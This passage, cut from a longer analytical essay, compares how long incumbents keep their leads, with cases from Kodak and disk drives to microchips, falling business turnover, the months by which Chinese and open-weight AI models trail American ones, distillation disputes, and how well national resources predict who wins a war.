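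King also uses the film manufacturer Kodak to question whether a leader should always defend its market. Kodak did what Christensen recommended, and for a time led the North American digital camera market with a 28% share. But digital cameras were a small, low-margin business with no film sales to follow, and Kodak went bankrupt. Its rival Fujifilm also made some digital cameras, but mostly applied its skill with thin chemical films to other products, such as coatings for flat screens. By 2017 it was a $21 billion business, with about 5% of that from digital cameras. Fujifilm kept its resources by letting its old market go, so judging it only by its share of photography would make it look like a failure.

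### Being first and being biggest

In the 1980s most researchers believed that the first company to sell a new product usually kept a large advantage. In surveys of businesses, pioneers had an average market share of about 30%, against 13% for late entrants. Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, suspected that the surveys were misleading because they covered only companies that still existed. They read hundreds of articles and books, many published when the products were new, to find out which company had sold each product first.

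In the 36 product categories where the first seller could be traced, 47% of pioneers had failed, meaning their brand was no longer sold in that category. Pioneers' average market share was 10%, and only 11% of pioneers still led their categories. In categories that began after the Second World War, pioneers held first place for 12 years on average, but the median was five years.

| Product | First seller | Leader around 1990 |
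|---|---|---|
| Personal computers | MITS, 1975 | IBM, 1981 |
| Disposable nappies | Chux, 1950 | Pampers and Luvs, 1961 |
| Copying machines | 3M, 1950 | Xerox, 1959 |
| Video recorders | Ampex, 1963 | RCA/Matsushita, 1977 |
| Vegetable shortening | Crisco, 1911 | Crisco, 1911 |

Leaving out failed pioneers, which count as having no market share, raises the pioneers' average share from 10% to 19%. The rest of the difference from the surveys comes partly from faulty memories. In one big database, 52% of firms called themselves pioneers. Employees of a successful company tend to believe that it came first, and nobody is left at the failed one to contradict them. In the 1960s, the magazine Financial World called Howard Johnson's the pioneer of restaurant franchising and the most fabulous success story among restaurant chains, a description most people today would guess referred to McDonald's.

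The companies that led while a market was starting to grow fast did much better than the pioneers, although they had entered 13 years later on average. Only 8% of these early leaders had failed, their average share was 28%, and more than half still led. Part of their advantage follows from the definition, because a company counts as an early leader only after it has beaten its first rivals. MIT Sloan Management Review's *First to Market, First to Fail?* attributes lasting leadership to vision, persistence, commitment, innovation and good use of existing assets, though some of these are easier to recognise after a company has succeeded.

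These results bear less on resource head starts than they seem to. IBM won as a fast follower, but it was the giant of the computer industry and MITS was a small firm, so IBM was the incumbent in terms of resources. Procter & Gamble was likewise a large company when it launched Pampers. The pioneers' head start in time often mattered less than a rival's head start in money, factories and salesmen. Xerox is a counterexample, since it competed with 3M and Kodak and overtook both.

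Even when a pioneer survives, its lead also tends to shrink. *The Impact of Leadtime and Years of Competitive Rivalry*, a study of 34 kinds of frequently bought consumer goods, found that surviving pioneers did better the longer they had the market to themselves, but that the second company to enter slowly eroded this advantage and eliminated it after more than two decades. This corresponds to a λ slightly below zero in the gap equation. According to Kellogg Insight's *The Second Mover Advantage*, pioneers do best when the product won't be on sale for long, as with software for the year 2000 bug, or when changing brands would be expensive for the customer.

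Established brands can last far longer than five years. The trade magazine Advertising Age compared the leaders of 25 product categories in 1923 with those of 1983. Nineteen were still first and all were still in the top five, including Coca-Cola, Gillette and Campbell's soup. The report was about long-lasting leaders, so its categories probably aren't typical. Products in these categories also changed slowly. Gillette could develop a better razor as easily as its rivals could, and no new product replaced soup. Technology changes faster in durable goods, and Golder and Tellis found that 67% of pioneers failed there, compared with 28% for goods that people use up and buy again.

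### Do leaders stop inventing?

Major changes in technology threaten market leaders less if the leaders often make big inventions themselves. *The Incumbent's Curse?* (2000), Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis's historical study of radical innovations in household durables and office products, found that small firms and outsiders were slightly more likely to introduce them over the whole period, but that large firms and incumbents had been more likely to do so since the Second World War. *Patenting with the stars* (2023), by Autor, Salomons and Seegmiller, similarly found that the largest American firms produced a large share of patented innovation over eight decades, and that their innovations were technologically distinct from those of other firms.

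Large firms may invent more because good inventors made them large. In the early microchip industry, though, laboratories gained leads almost at random, as in van de Rijt's experiments.

In the mid-1950s, American companies researched two semiconductors that were near substitutes, silicon and germanium. In 1957 eight engineers who couldn't stand their boss, the Nobel laureate William Shockley, left to found Fairchild Semiconductor. Within months one of them, Jean Hoerni, thought of coating silicon with a layer of its own oxide to protect the circuits from impurities. The method didn't work on germanium, whose oxide has worse properties. Laboratories that happened to have chosen silicon now had a head start in microchips, while much of the work on germanium lost its value.

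*The making of high-tech clusters* (Zeng, 2024) compares laboratories that chose germanium with those that chose silicon within the same fields of research. Before the breakthrough, the two groups were similar on most measures in the data. By 1965, choosing germanium had reduced a laboratory's microchip patents in a field by about 41%, equivalent to a delay of roughly three years. The silicon laboratories also went on producing more advanced inventions and new products, but they gained no lead in basic physics.

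In the petition and song experiments, most leads that researchers assigned faded. The silicon lead seems to have lasted longer because each invention gave the laboratory skills it could use in the next one, which a download count doesn't do. But the paper is a preliminary draft, and a lead in patents needn't become a lead in sales. Fairchild lost two of its founders, Robert Noyce and Gordon Moore, who left in 1968 to start Intel.

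The leading laboratories also shared some of their knowledge. They published more about how to make chips, which helped potential customers adopt their designs, but withheld experimental details that would have helped competitors. Most of this sharing happened at meetings of engineers who lived near one another, and the areas around silicon laboratories attracted more inventors and companies. A leader may therefore share part of an innovation to strengthen its own position.

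### Leaders have become harder to displace

Bessen, Denk and colleagues (2020), in *Declining Industrial Dynamism*, measured how often the four American firms with the most sales in each industry were no longer in the top four a few years later. This happened more and more often from 1970 to 2000, but the rate has since fallen sharply. Michel, summarizing the work, notes that smaller firms also jumped into the top four less often, and that the pattern was the same among the 100 largest firms.

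In *Declining Industrial Disruption* (2021), Bessen and colleagues examine possible reasons why market leaders are displaced less often. The gaps between top firms and the next tier in economies of scale, acquisitions, research spending and lobbying did not widen around the time displacement began to fall, as they should have if these factors were protecting the leaders. However, the gap in spending on software that firms develop for their own use widened a lot. Walmart and Amazon, for example, built systems to manage stock and speed up deliveries that rivals can't buy from a supplier.

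Bessen and colleagues think this software caused most of the decline. But many other things changed around 2000, and an average across industries can hide different causes in each. Mergers clearly mattered in disk drives. *Mergers, Innovation, and Entry-Exit Dynamics* (Igami and Uetake, 2016) describes how about a dozen global drive makers became three in twenty years. Its simulations suggest that regulators should start blocking mergers once five or fewer firms remain.

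The software explanation fits a broader one, that knowledge now spreads more slowly from leading firms to the rest. Zeng notes that other economists have linked this slower spread to the declining turnover of firms. The slower spread would also explain why a similar amount of money buys more protection now than in 1970. Foreigners copied British machines within years despite Parliament's ban on exporting them, but competitors cannot take apart a program that runs only on Walmart's own computers.

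More recent work mostly agrees about the direction. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026) list 105 studies of whether innovation has become less disruptive. The evidence largely points to a decline, including in how often firms displace one another, although some fields show a rebound. The list does not establish how good each study is, and many of the studies concern scientific papers, patents or music, where "disruptive" does not mean displacing a company. The IMF's *America Must Rediscover Its Dynamism* (2024) links slower US productivity growth to the shortage of new firms and the growth of large incumbents.

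Displacement is still costly when it happens. Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Creative Destruction*, compare each company's description of its technology in its annual report with other firms' patents. Companies whose technology overlaps more with others' new inventions later have lower profits, lower sales and fewer workers.

### Competition without force

Laws against violence and theft protect companies that challenge a market leader. Walmart may undercut a small shop, hire away its manager or buy its building, but it may not burn the building down. A newcomer with 1% of a market can rely on courts to enforce its contracts and can raise money from investors who expect it to grow, so its own resources don't limit it the way Pizarro's 168 men limited him. Antitrust laws may also stop a leader from buying a promising rival.

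Leaders also have protection, since a start-up can't seize a bigger firm's bank account or wreck its factories and has to win customers one at a time, which usually takes years. If a challenger were willing to use force, an incumbent might have far less time to respond than Kodak had.

Laws can also prevent an incumbent from responding. In 30 of Christensen's 77 cases, experts doubted that the incumbents were able to respond, and in some of these the obstacle was a rule. American airlines, for instance, couldn't compete freely on price until 1978. Otto and SammyDMartin have the same worry about defensive AI, which would have to obey laws that an attacker could ignore.

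A company's owners also have less at stake than a country's citizens. Shareholders can sell, and they may do best if an ageing business pays out its profits and slowly closes. Golder and Tellis give this as one reason pioneers lose their lead. The established drive makers that never switched may have made the right choice for their owners.

### The five case questions

The incumbents are the established drive makers in the first column, the first sellers in the second, and the laboratories that had chosen silicon in the third. The challengers in the third column are the laboratories that had chosen germanium.

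| Question | Disk drives | First sellers of new products | Silicon laboratories, 1957–65 |
|---|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | Existing customers, and less than half the newcomers' cost of switching | 13 years on average over the later leader, but often with few resources | None before 1957, then about three years |
| What did the challenger bring? | Smaller drives for new kinds of computer | Improved products and, often, a much larger company | Similar research skills, but in the wrong material |
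| How fast could others copy it? | Established firms that switched were about two years behind | It varied, and pioneers failed more often in fast-changing durable goods | About three years, with the challenger as the copier |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, but about half never switched | Usually, since markets took years to grow | Yes, and it kept inventing |
| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Lost by about half the firms at each change of size | Usually gone within five years in postwar markets | Held until at least 1965 |

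## Leads among AI developers since 2022

Leads in AI have been short for several reasons. One is that a developer can pay to use a rival's best model, ask it millions of questions and train its own model on the answers, whereas Walmart's competitors can't take apart its private software. OpenAI was well ahead when it released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 four months later. By March 2026 it ranked fourth on Arena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) lists ratings of 1,503 for Anthropic, 1,495 for xAI, 1,494 for Google and 1,481 for OpenAI.

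The lead among AI developers can change within weeks. On an index kept by the research institute Epoch AI, Google's Gemini 3 Pro took a narrow lead in November 2025, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 edged past it about three weeks later. The United States has led for much longer than any one company. Epoch AI reports that every model to top the index since 2023 has been American.

### How many months behind

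Most measurements concern the gap between closed and open-weight models or the gap between American and Chinese developers. Customers can use a closed model only through a service the developer controls, while anyone can download an open-weight model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, and run it. In 2026 the two gaps are nearly the same, because the best open-weight models are Chinese.

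Epoch AI combines models' results on many standard tests into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no model was clearly better. It put the average gap between the two dates at four months, up from an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025.

The four-month estimate of the lag is generous to open-weight models, because it counts one as having caught up if it comes out ahead in as few as 5% of simulated rescorings. The lag rises to six months if the model's best-estimate score has to be higher. The average gap in score was 8 points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI found that the top score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equals about seven months of progress.

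The US government's evaluation centre, CAISI, treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and

chance of solving the task = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty therefore solves it half the time. CAISI (2026) fitted this formula to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, was about as able as GPT-5, which was eight months older. The benchmarks DeepSeek reported implied a lag of only two months.

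Much of that difference comes from the choice of test. On three mathematics contests, both V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 scored 96% or more, which leaves almost no room for a gap. On PortBench, an unpublished test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, GPT-5.5 scored 78% and V4 Pro 44%. Developers can tune a model to public tests but not to ones they have never seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 months on public ones.

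Later evaluations gave similar results. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) covers a model from the Beijing company Z.ai. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, also tested the model for hacking ability. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 estimate for the model's successor.

| Evaluator | Follower | Ability tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, January to May 2026 | General | 4 months, or 6 on the stricter test |
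| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | General | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | General | About 6 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

Some widely quoted figures make the gap look much smaller. The Next Web (2026) reports the AI Index's finding that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% in March 2026, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 percentage points on major benchmarks in May 2023. The 2.7% is the difference between Arena ratings of 1,503 and 1,464, but these ratings have no natural zero, so the percentage means little. If Arena's points work like the chess ratings that inspired them, a 39-point lead means voters prefer the American model about 56% of the time.

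Chinese models' lag in months has shown no clear trend since about 2024. It has averaged seven months since 2023, ranging from 4 to 14. UK AISI estimated that earlier open-weight models trailed by 6 to 10 months in hacking, and that gap has since narrowed. By contrast, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind.

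The gap in ability can also widen while the lag in time stays the same. Before reasoning models arrived, the top score on Epoch AI's index rose by about 6 points a year, so a follower seven months behind trailed by about 3.5 points. At 14 points a year, the same follower trails by about 8 points.

### o1 and DeepSeek-R1

On 12 September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first of these reasoning models. OpenAI had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to train o1 to write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. It said that o1's results improved with more of this training and with more time spent reasoning. It didn't publish the method, and it showed users only a summary of the reasoning, partly to stop competitors from training on the full text.

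The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later. On a hard American mathematics contest, it scored 79.8% to o1's 79.2%. DeepSeek also published the weights and a paper on the method, whose central experiment went like this:

1. Start with V3, an ordinary language model that DeepSeek had finished in December.
2. Give it mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and have it try each one several times.
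3. Adjust the model to make the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely.
4. Repeat many times.

The model's score on the contest rose from about 16% to over 70%, and it began to check its own work without worked examples to imitate. Its writing was hard to follow, so for the final R1, DeepSeek added a small set of readable examples and further rounds of training.

DeepSeek took the general idea of a reasoning model from OpenAI, along with the knowledge that it worked, much as Soviet physicists learned from Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. DeepSeek contributed a simple recipe that others could use. Google and Alibaba also released early reasoning models before the end of 2024, so OpenAI had probably given away the most valuable part of the secret with its announcement.

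How much DeepSeek took directly from American models is disputed. In a September 2026 advisory, reported in CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*, three US agencies allege that DeepSeek used answers from Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok 4 to make training data for R1 and another model. But Grok 4 came out in July 2025, six months after R1, so at least the Grok 4 claim must concern later versions. R1's basic training loop doesn't need a rival's answers, and OpenAI hid o1's full reasoning. Copied answers could still have improved V3 or the final polishing of R1.

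Computing power mattered less here than in most AI advances. DeepSeek reported that the final training run for V3 cost $5.6 million, and later that turning V3 into R1 cost about $300,000 more. These figures leave out earlier experiments and, according to the advisory, the cost of data taken from American models. Even so, Epoch AI estimates that R1 took less than a fifth of the computing power that GPT-4 had needed two years earlier.

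The new kind of training took little computing to copy because nobody had yet scaled it up. Grok 4 came out six months after R1, and Epoch AI roughly estimates that xAI used more than a hundred times as much computing for it as DeepSeek had for R1. Open-weight models' lag was smallest around R1's release and has been larger since.

### How AI advances spread

The oldest channel is publication. In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, a design built around attention, the mechanism by which a model relates each piece of text to the others. Nearly every large language model now uses attention. American developers have since become more secretive, and OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 left out the model's size and how much computing it had used. Chinese developers now publish many of the useful ideas, which American developers can also read. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with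 the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) quotes an analyst who credits Chinese developers with cutting the calculations that attention requires by a factor of about ten.

Staff who change employers take unpublished know-how with them. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, and California, where most of the leading American developers are based, generally doesn't enforce contracts that bar employees from joining competitors. In 2025 Meta hired researchers from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic at very high salaries. Its Muse Spark model from April 2026 scored about the same on Epoch AI's index as Anthropic's best model from two months earlier. Meta was also spending heavily on chips, so hiring alone doesn't explain the result. Movement between countries has slowed, and the AI Index reports that the flow of AI talent to the United States has fallen by 89% since 2017.

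Distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers, has become the most disputed channel. According to Just Security, Anthropic said in February 2026 that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. The September advisory also names Alibaba, StepFun and Z.ai, and describes distillation as the core of the companies' strategy. The Chinese government calls the accusations groundless.

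Distillation is hard to block without shutting out customers. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026) describes resellers who hide where requests come from, and systems that switch to another route as soon as one fails. The agencies suggest that developers quietly alter their answers to suspected copiers, but this would also give worse answers to customers who were wrongly suspected. A follower can only copy a model that already exists, so distillation can shorten a lag but is unlikely to put the follower in the lead. This fits the record, in which followers have trailed by seven months and never led.

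Once a developer releases a model's weights for download, it can't take them back, and users can remove the safeguards. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn published fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the update, at about $1,000 each. A careless or malicious group can therefore start about half a year behind the best released models without paying for the training.

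Theft of a closed model's weights would remove even that delay, but the best-known cases were not thefts of that kind. In 2024 American prosecutors charged a former Google engineer, Linwei Ding, with copying hundreds of confidential files about the company's AI chips and data centres. In 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's first Llama model online about a week after Meta offered them to approved researchers, but Llama wasn't among the very best models.

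### Computing power, money and users

Followers are much further behind in resources than in quality. The United States has 74% of the world's computing power, according to a White House report that Osmonbekov cites. Chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon supplied 96% of AI computing capacity in late 2025, according to AI Index figures in an American Action Forum article, though this share is based on who designed the chips, not who owns them. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) combined, and that OpenAI spent even more.

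American export controls on advanced chips explain part of this gap. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes China's shortage of computing power as large and growing, even though Chinese developers smuggle chips and rent remote access to foreign machines. Anthropic, which competes with these developers, argues that Chinese researchers are excellent but held back by a lack of computing power.

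Investment and revenue are also concentrated. Private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to CIW's *China closes the AI model gap but trails the U.S* (2026). Including state funds would raise China's total. OpenAI had about $13 billion in revenue in 2025 and China's Z.ai had $105 million, though Z.ai's revenue has doubled every year since 2022.

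Usage is more mixed. OpenAI said in October 2025 that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, but in July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers choose among hundreds of models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). OpenRouter attracts people who shop around, so its rankings probably overstate the Chinese share of the whole market. A company that downloads a model and runs it on its own machines may also pay the developer nothing, so wide use doesn't necessarily bring in money for the next generation of chips.

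Developers with at least ten times the computing power of their rivals have led them by roughly half a year in model quality. Their advantage may be larger in deployment, since a developer with ten times the chips can run ten times as many copies of an equally good model.

### Models that nobody outside has tested

All these lags compare models that evaluators could test, and developers don't release everything they build. The true lead is roughly

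measured lag + time the leader holds models back − time the follower holds models back

If the measured lag is seven months, and the leader waits four months before releasing a model while the follower waits one, the true lead is ten months.

Anthropic at first gave Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so the model gives some idea of how much a comparison of publicly available models can miss. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, CAISI scored GLM-5.2 at 21%, GPT-5.5 at 41% and Mythos Preview at 57%. Comparing only the publicly available models would have missed almost half of the gap between GLM-5.2 and Mythos Preview. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the gap is hidden now, and the hidden part would matter most if a private model were speeding up work on its successor.

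### The five case questions

In the first column, OpenAI is the incumbent and DeepSeek is the challenger. In the second, the American developers are the incumbents and the Chinese developers as a group are the challengers.

| Question | o1 and R1, 2024–25 | American and Chinese developers, 2023–26 |
|---|---|---|
| How big was the lead? | The only reasoning model, and far more money | 4 to 14 months in quality, and 23 to 1 in private investment in 2025 |
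| What did the challenger bring? | A simple training recipe and a cheap model that anyone could download | Efficient methods, open weights and, allegedly, American models' answers |
| How fast could others copy it? | Just over four months, with the challenger as the copier | About seven months on average, with the challengers as the copiers |
| Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Yes, and it released a better model, o3, in April 2025 | Yes, and it kept producing new models and restricted chip exports |
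| Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? | Almost gone in January 2025, then reopened | Held at roughly half a year in quality, and probably grew in computing power |

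## Conditions that went with lasting leads

American AI developers have led Chinese ones by roughly half a year since 2023, one of the steadier leads in the nine cases. Most of the other incumbents lost ground quickly, won it back, or both. Several cases contain more than one contest, so the table gives the main one for each.

| Case | How big was the lead? | What did the challenger bring? | How fast could others copy it? | Did the incumbent have time to respond? | Did the lead grow, hold or shrink? |
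|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Richer against poorer European states, 1500–1780 | From slight to 20 to 1 in revenue | Forts and allies | Weapons quickly, tax systems slowly or never | Usually | No clear advantage before 1650, then tended to grow |
| Aztecs and Incas against Spain | Millions of people against hundreds of soldiers | Steel, horses, allies and smallpox | Not in time | Little in Mexico, almost none in Peru | Collapsed |
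| British navy, 1858–1914 | About 2 to 1 under sail | Ironclads, then German money for dreadnoughts | Three to five years | Yes, because no war came | Nearly vanished twice, recovered twice |
| British industry, 1860–1913 | 20% of world manufacturing, against 7% for America | Larger populations and more productive factories | Machines in years, skills in decades | Decades | Shrank, and was gone by 1900 |
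| Allies against Germany, 1940–45 | 2.4 to 1 in prewar output | Massed tanks with radios and air support | Two and a half to four years | Days for France, years for the others | Shrank until 1941, then grew |
| American atomic monopoly, 1945–49 | Total, but with few bombs | Good physicists, spies and a crash programme | Four years | Yes, but it expected longer | Gone in 1949 |
| United States in Vietnam, 1965–75 | 10 to 1 in people and soldiers | Guerrilla war, a regular army and allies | Copying was little use | Yes, but delay helped the challenger | Held at home, gone in Vietnam |
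| Established disk drive makers | Existing customers and cheaper switching | Smaller drives | About two years | Yes, but about half never switched | Lost by about half the firms at each change |
| American against Chinese AI developers, 2023–26 | 4 to 14 months in quality, 23 to 1 in private investment | Efficient methods, open weights and, allegedly, American models' answers | About seven months | Yes | Held in quality |

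### Three kinds of loss

The outcomes in the last column differ greatly in severity. Some incumbents lost a battle or a market but kept the means to carry on. The Soviet Union lost whole armies in 1941 but won the war, and Fujifilm let its film business shrink but prospered in other products.

Others lost a position abroad, as France did in Algeria and the United States did in Vietnam and Afghanistan. A great power can lose a position without losing many battles. The Tyee's *War And Power Oddly Cheering* (2025), a review of a newer book by the historian Phillips Payson O'Brien, repeats his remark that the Americans won every battle in Vietnam but lost the war. This is close to true of the big engagements, but much of the guerrilla fighting went badly for the Americans.

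A few incumbents disappeared altogether: the Aztec and Inca empires, Poland, Assad's government and the drive makers that stayed with the old disk size. In every case except the drive makers, an enemy could march into the incumbent's capital. North Vietnam couldn't march on Washington, and the German army couldn't cross the Channel. Yet a simple tally of wars counts both the American withdrawal from Vietnam and the fall of the Incas as defeats for the larger side.

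### Size, copying and time

The size of a lead was a poor guide to how long it lasted. The Aztecs and Incas far outnumbered the Spanish but fell fastest. The United States had a monopoly on atomic weapons for only four years. Its economy was a thousand times as large as Afghanistan's, but it didn't keep the Taliban out of Kabul. The Royal Navy, with a lead of about 2 to 1, stayed ahead through two revolutions in warship design.

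Much of the larger side's strength never reached the fight. The United States sent a quarter of 1% of its people to Vietnam, and it had only six atomic bombs at the end of 1945. In 1940, the Allies had their best troops in Belgium when the Germans crossed the Meuse. Size mattered more once both sides fought in similar ways and had time to bring up their resources, as with ironclads after 1862 and the Allies after 1942.

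Fast copying helps whichever side is doing it. It saved the Royal Navy twice and ended the atomic monopoly. But about half of the drive makers could have copied their challengers and didn't, and copying was useless to an army hunting guerrillas. Lancashire kept its lead in cotton long after foreigners had learned its methods. Chinese AI developers copy American advances in about seven months, which has limited the American lead but not ended it, because the leaders keep advancing.

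Every incumbent in the table that kept its lead had time to respond. This is partly true by definition, since an incumbent that survives the first blow has gained time. Depth matters too. In 1941 the Soviet Union could move about 1,500 factories out of Germany's reach. The Aztecs drove the Spaniards out in 1520 and had most of a year before they returned, but smallpox struck during part of that time. Time alone often wasn't enough. British manufacturers had decades, the Americans had twenty years in Afghanistan, and China had centuries of experience with gunpowder before European guns overtook its own.

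### Old assets, unity and stakes

Leaders that made their own products or ships obsolete usually did better than those that protected them. Britain stayed ahead after building HMS Dreadnought, which made its own older battleships obsolete. Most established disk drive makers that switched to 3.5-inch disks survived, and none of those that stayed with the old size did. American AI developers replace their own best models several times a year. Kodak is an exception, because it went into digital cameras early and still went bankrupt. The Royal Navy of the 1870s and 1880s is another, because it kept outdated guns for years and came to no harm, since nobody attacked.

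Disunity did the most damage where an incumbent ruled people who wanted to be rid of it, as in Mexico, or depended on soldiers who expected their own side to lose, as in Afghanistan. Governments can also weaken their own armies. Stalin's execution of many of his senior officers is an extreme example. *Civil-military Pathologies and Defeat in War* includes relations between governments and their armed forces among scholars' explanations for the defeat of richer states. But divided sides sometimes came out ahead. Germany went to war as one country and lost to an alliance of capitalists and communists. The Spaniards fought a civil war among themselves in Peru and still won. Europe's quarrelling states overtook China in guns during decades when China was a single empire.

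High stakes kept North Vietnam and the Soviet Union fighting through losses that would probably have ended a less important war. But high stakes didn't guarantee victory. The Aztecs fought for their capital street by street and lost it, and Assad lost even though he had more at stake than Russia or Iran, whose help he couldn't replace. Stakes seem to determine how much of its resources a side will use, which matters most when its enemy is using only a small part of its own.

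### Secrecy and force

Secrecy usually did little to prolong leads. Britain's ban on exporting machines failed, better security might have prolonged the atomic monopoly by a year or two, and OpenAI's lead with o1 lasted about four months even though its method was unpublished. China's long monopoly on silk-making is the main exception, and Walmart's private software may be another. Unwritten skills, such as those in Lancashire's mills, protected leads for longer than laws against sharing knowledge with foreigners.

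Secrecy helped challengers more than leaders. Atahualpa didn't expect Pizarro's ambush, and the first Soviet atomic test came several years earlier than the CIA thought likely. But France failed to hide its ironclad La Gloire, and Britain had a rival ship at sea within about two years.

The quickest collapses all involved violence. France fell in six weeks and Tenochtitlan in a little over two years, whereas British industry took decades to lose first place. But force did not always work quickly, and the garrison of Ostend held out for three years. Peace did not always preserve a lead either. The Royal Navy lost its majority in the newest warships in 1862 without any fighting, though peace gave it time to rebuild.

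### How well resources predict who wins a war

Nine cases are too few to establish a base rate, especially since some were chosen because they are famous. Many political scientists have looked for one in the Correlates of War, a set of databases begun at the University of Michigan. Its index of national power averages each state's share of the world's population, city dwellers, steel output, energy use, soldiers and military spending.

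*Military Power* (Biddle 2006) checks measures such as gross national product, population, military spending and troop numbers against the Correlates of War data, and judges them "no better than coin flips" at predicting real military outcomes. Biddle argues that they predict poorly because they neglect how armies fight. On his account, armies since 1918 have survived modern firepower by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups under supporting fire and keeping reserves well behind the front, and numbers help only an army that can do this.

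Two battles illustrate the argument. In March 1918 German troops used these methods to break through British trenches with few tanks and only a modest advantage in numbers. In Operation Goodwood, in Normandy in July 1944, the British had far more tanks and aircraft than the Germans, but they attacked on a narrow front against a deep, well-hidden defence and failed. France's defeat in 1940 also fits the argument, since Gamelin had given up his reserve.

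Figures on material resources predict the outcomes of disputes better when the analysis goes beyond a simple ratio. Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, studied militarised disputes, which include threats and clashes short of war. The usual measure, one side's power divided by the total for both sides, was barely better than guessing. A machine-learning model trained on the same underlying data improved on guessing by about ten times as much, though that may still be a modest gain.

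The political scientist Michael Beckley thinks a country's resources should be measured net of what it must spend on feeding, policing and protecting its own people, whereas the usual measures are gross and add up everything it has. His rough formula for net resources is output multiplied by output per head. In 1938 China had about 1.4 times the output of Japan's empire but more than three times the people, so its score was less than about 65% of Japan's (1.4 × 1.4 / 3). The formula therefore puts Japan ahead, which matches the fighting that followed better than China's lead in gross output does. Surplus domestic product is another net measure, which subtracts what people need to survive. *The Balance of Power and War* compares it with the Correlates of War index.

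Evidence from battles supports the emphasis on income per head. In Beckley's study of 381 battles since 1900, summarised in the Wilson Quarterly (2010), income per head was the best predictor of the winner. Beckley treats Vietnam as an exception, but it may not be one, because his study concerns battles and the United States won most of the big ones there.

Other researchers credit political systems. Reiter and Stam (2002), in *Democracies at War*, found that democracies win about 80% of their wars. Biddle and Long, in *Democracy and Military Effectiveness*, attribute most of this success to a skilled population, good relations between soldiers and civilians, and Western culture, which tend to accompany democracy. Beckley found that these advantages disappear among countries with the same income per head, and that democracy then even seems to be a handicap. This suggests that part of the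 80% is an effect of wealth.

### Why the counts can mislead

Weak states often give way without fighting. Suppose a stronger and a weaker state have 100 disputes. In 80 of them the balance is obvious and the weaker state concedes. The other 20 become wars because both sides think they can win, and each wins ten. The stronger state gets its way in 90 of the 100 disputes, but a list of wars shows it winning half the time. Biddle raises this problem, and he added computer simulations partly because they don't depend on which wars happened. Carroll and Kenkel's data partly avoid the problem by including disputes that ended short of war, although a state that expects to lose may never start a dispute.

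Choosing wars carefully can also raise a state's win rate. In *War Initiators and War Winners*, Reed and Clark (2000) examined whether democracies win because they fight better or because they pick their opponents carefully, and argued that both could be true. Democracies did best in wars they had started, which is consistent with careful choice of opponents.

Governments may have become worse at choosing which wars to start, however. Lindley and Schildkraut found that the side that started a war won more than 70% of the time before 1900 but only about a third of the time since 1945, a decline they attribute to miscalculation. Attackers consider far more than steel and population when they forecast a war's outcome, so bad indices alone don't easily explain the decline. Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine is a recent example of miscalculation. The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises* reports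 O'Brien's complaint that experts had called Russia a great power despite its weak economy and corrupt politics.

Alliances distort the figures in two ways. States tend to ally against whoever is ahead, as most of Italy did against Charles VIII in 1495, so a leader may lose to a coalition even if it is stronger than each member. Databases that add up the members' resources also make the coalition look stronger than it is, because partners hold back and leave the effort to one another. Britain, for example, kept many of its fighters at home in May 1940. Poliscidata's *Coalition Strength Depends on Effort, Not Just Military Size* describes work by Brenton Kenkel and Kristopher Ramsay on why partners hold back.

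Coders must also decide what a war is and who won it. The richer side won the Second World War, but it lost in France in 1940 if that is counted as a separate war. Arreguín-Toft counted stalemates as defeats for the strong, and RAND counted Malaya as a win for the government even though that government was leaving. *Deficiency of Disparity* groups Japan's defeat of Russia in 1905 with the stalemate in Ukraine as cases where the outmatched side won or held out.

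The sample is also small. Biddle counts 46 wars between states in the twentieth century, 40 of them mainly conventional land wars. A measure with a true accuracy of 60% in predicting the winner would, by chance, get 23 or fewer of the 46 wars right about one time in nine.

### Which conditions have numbers behind them

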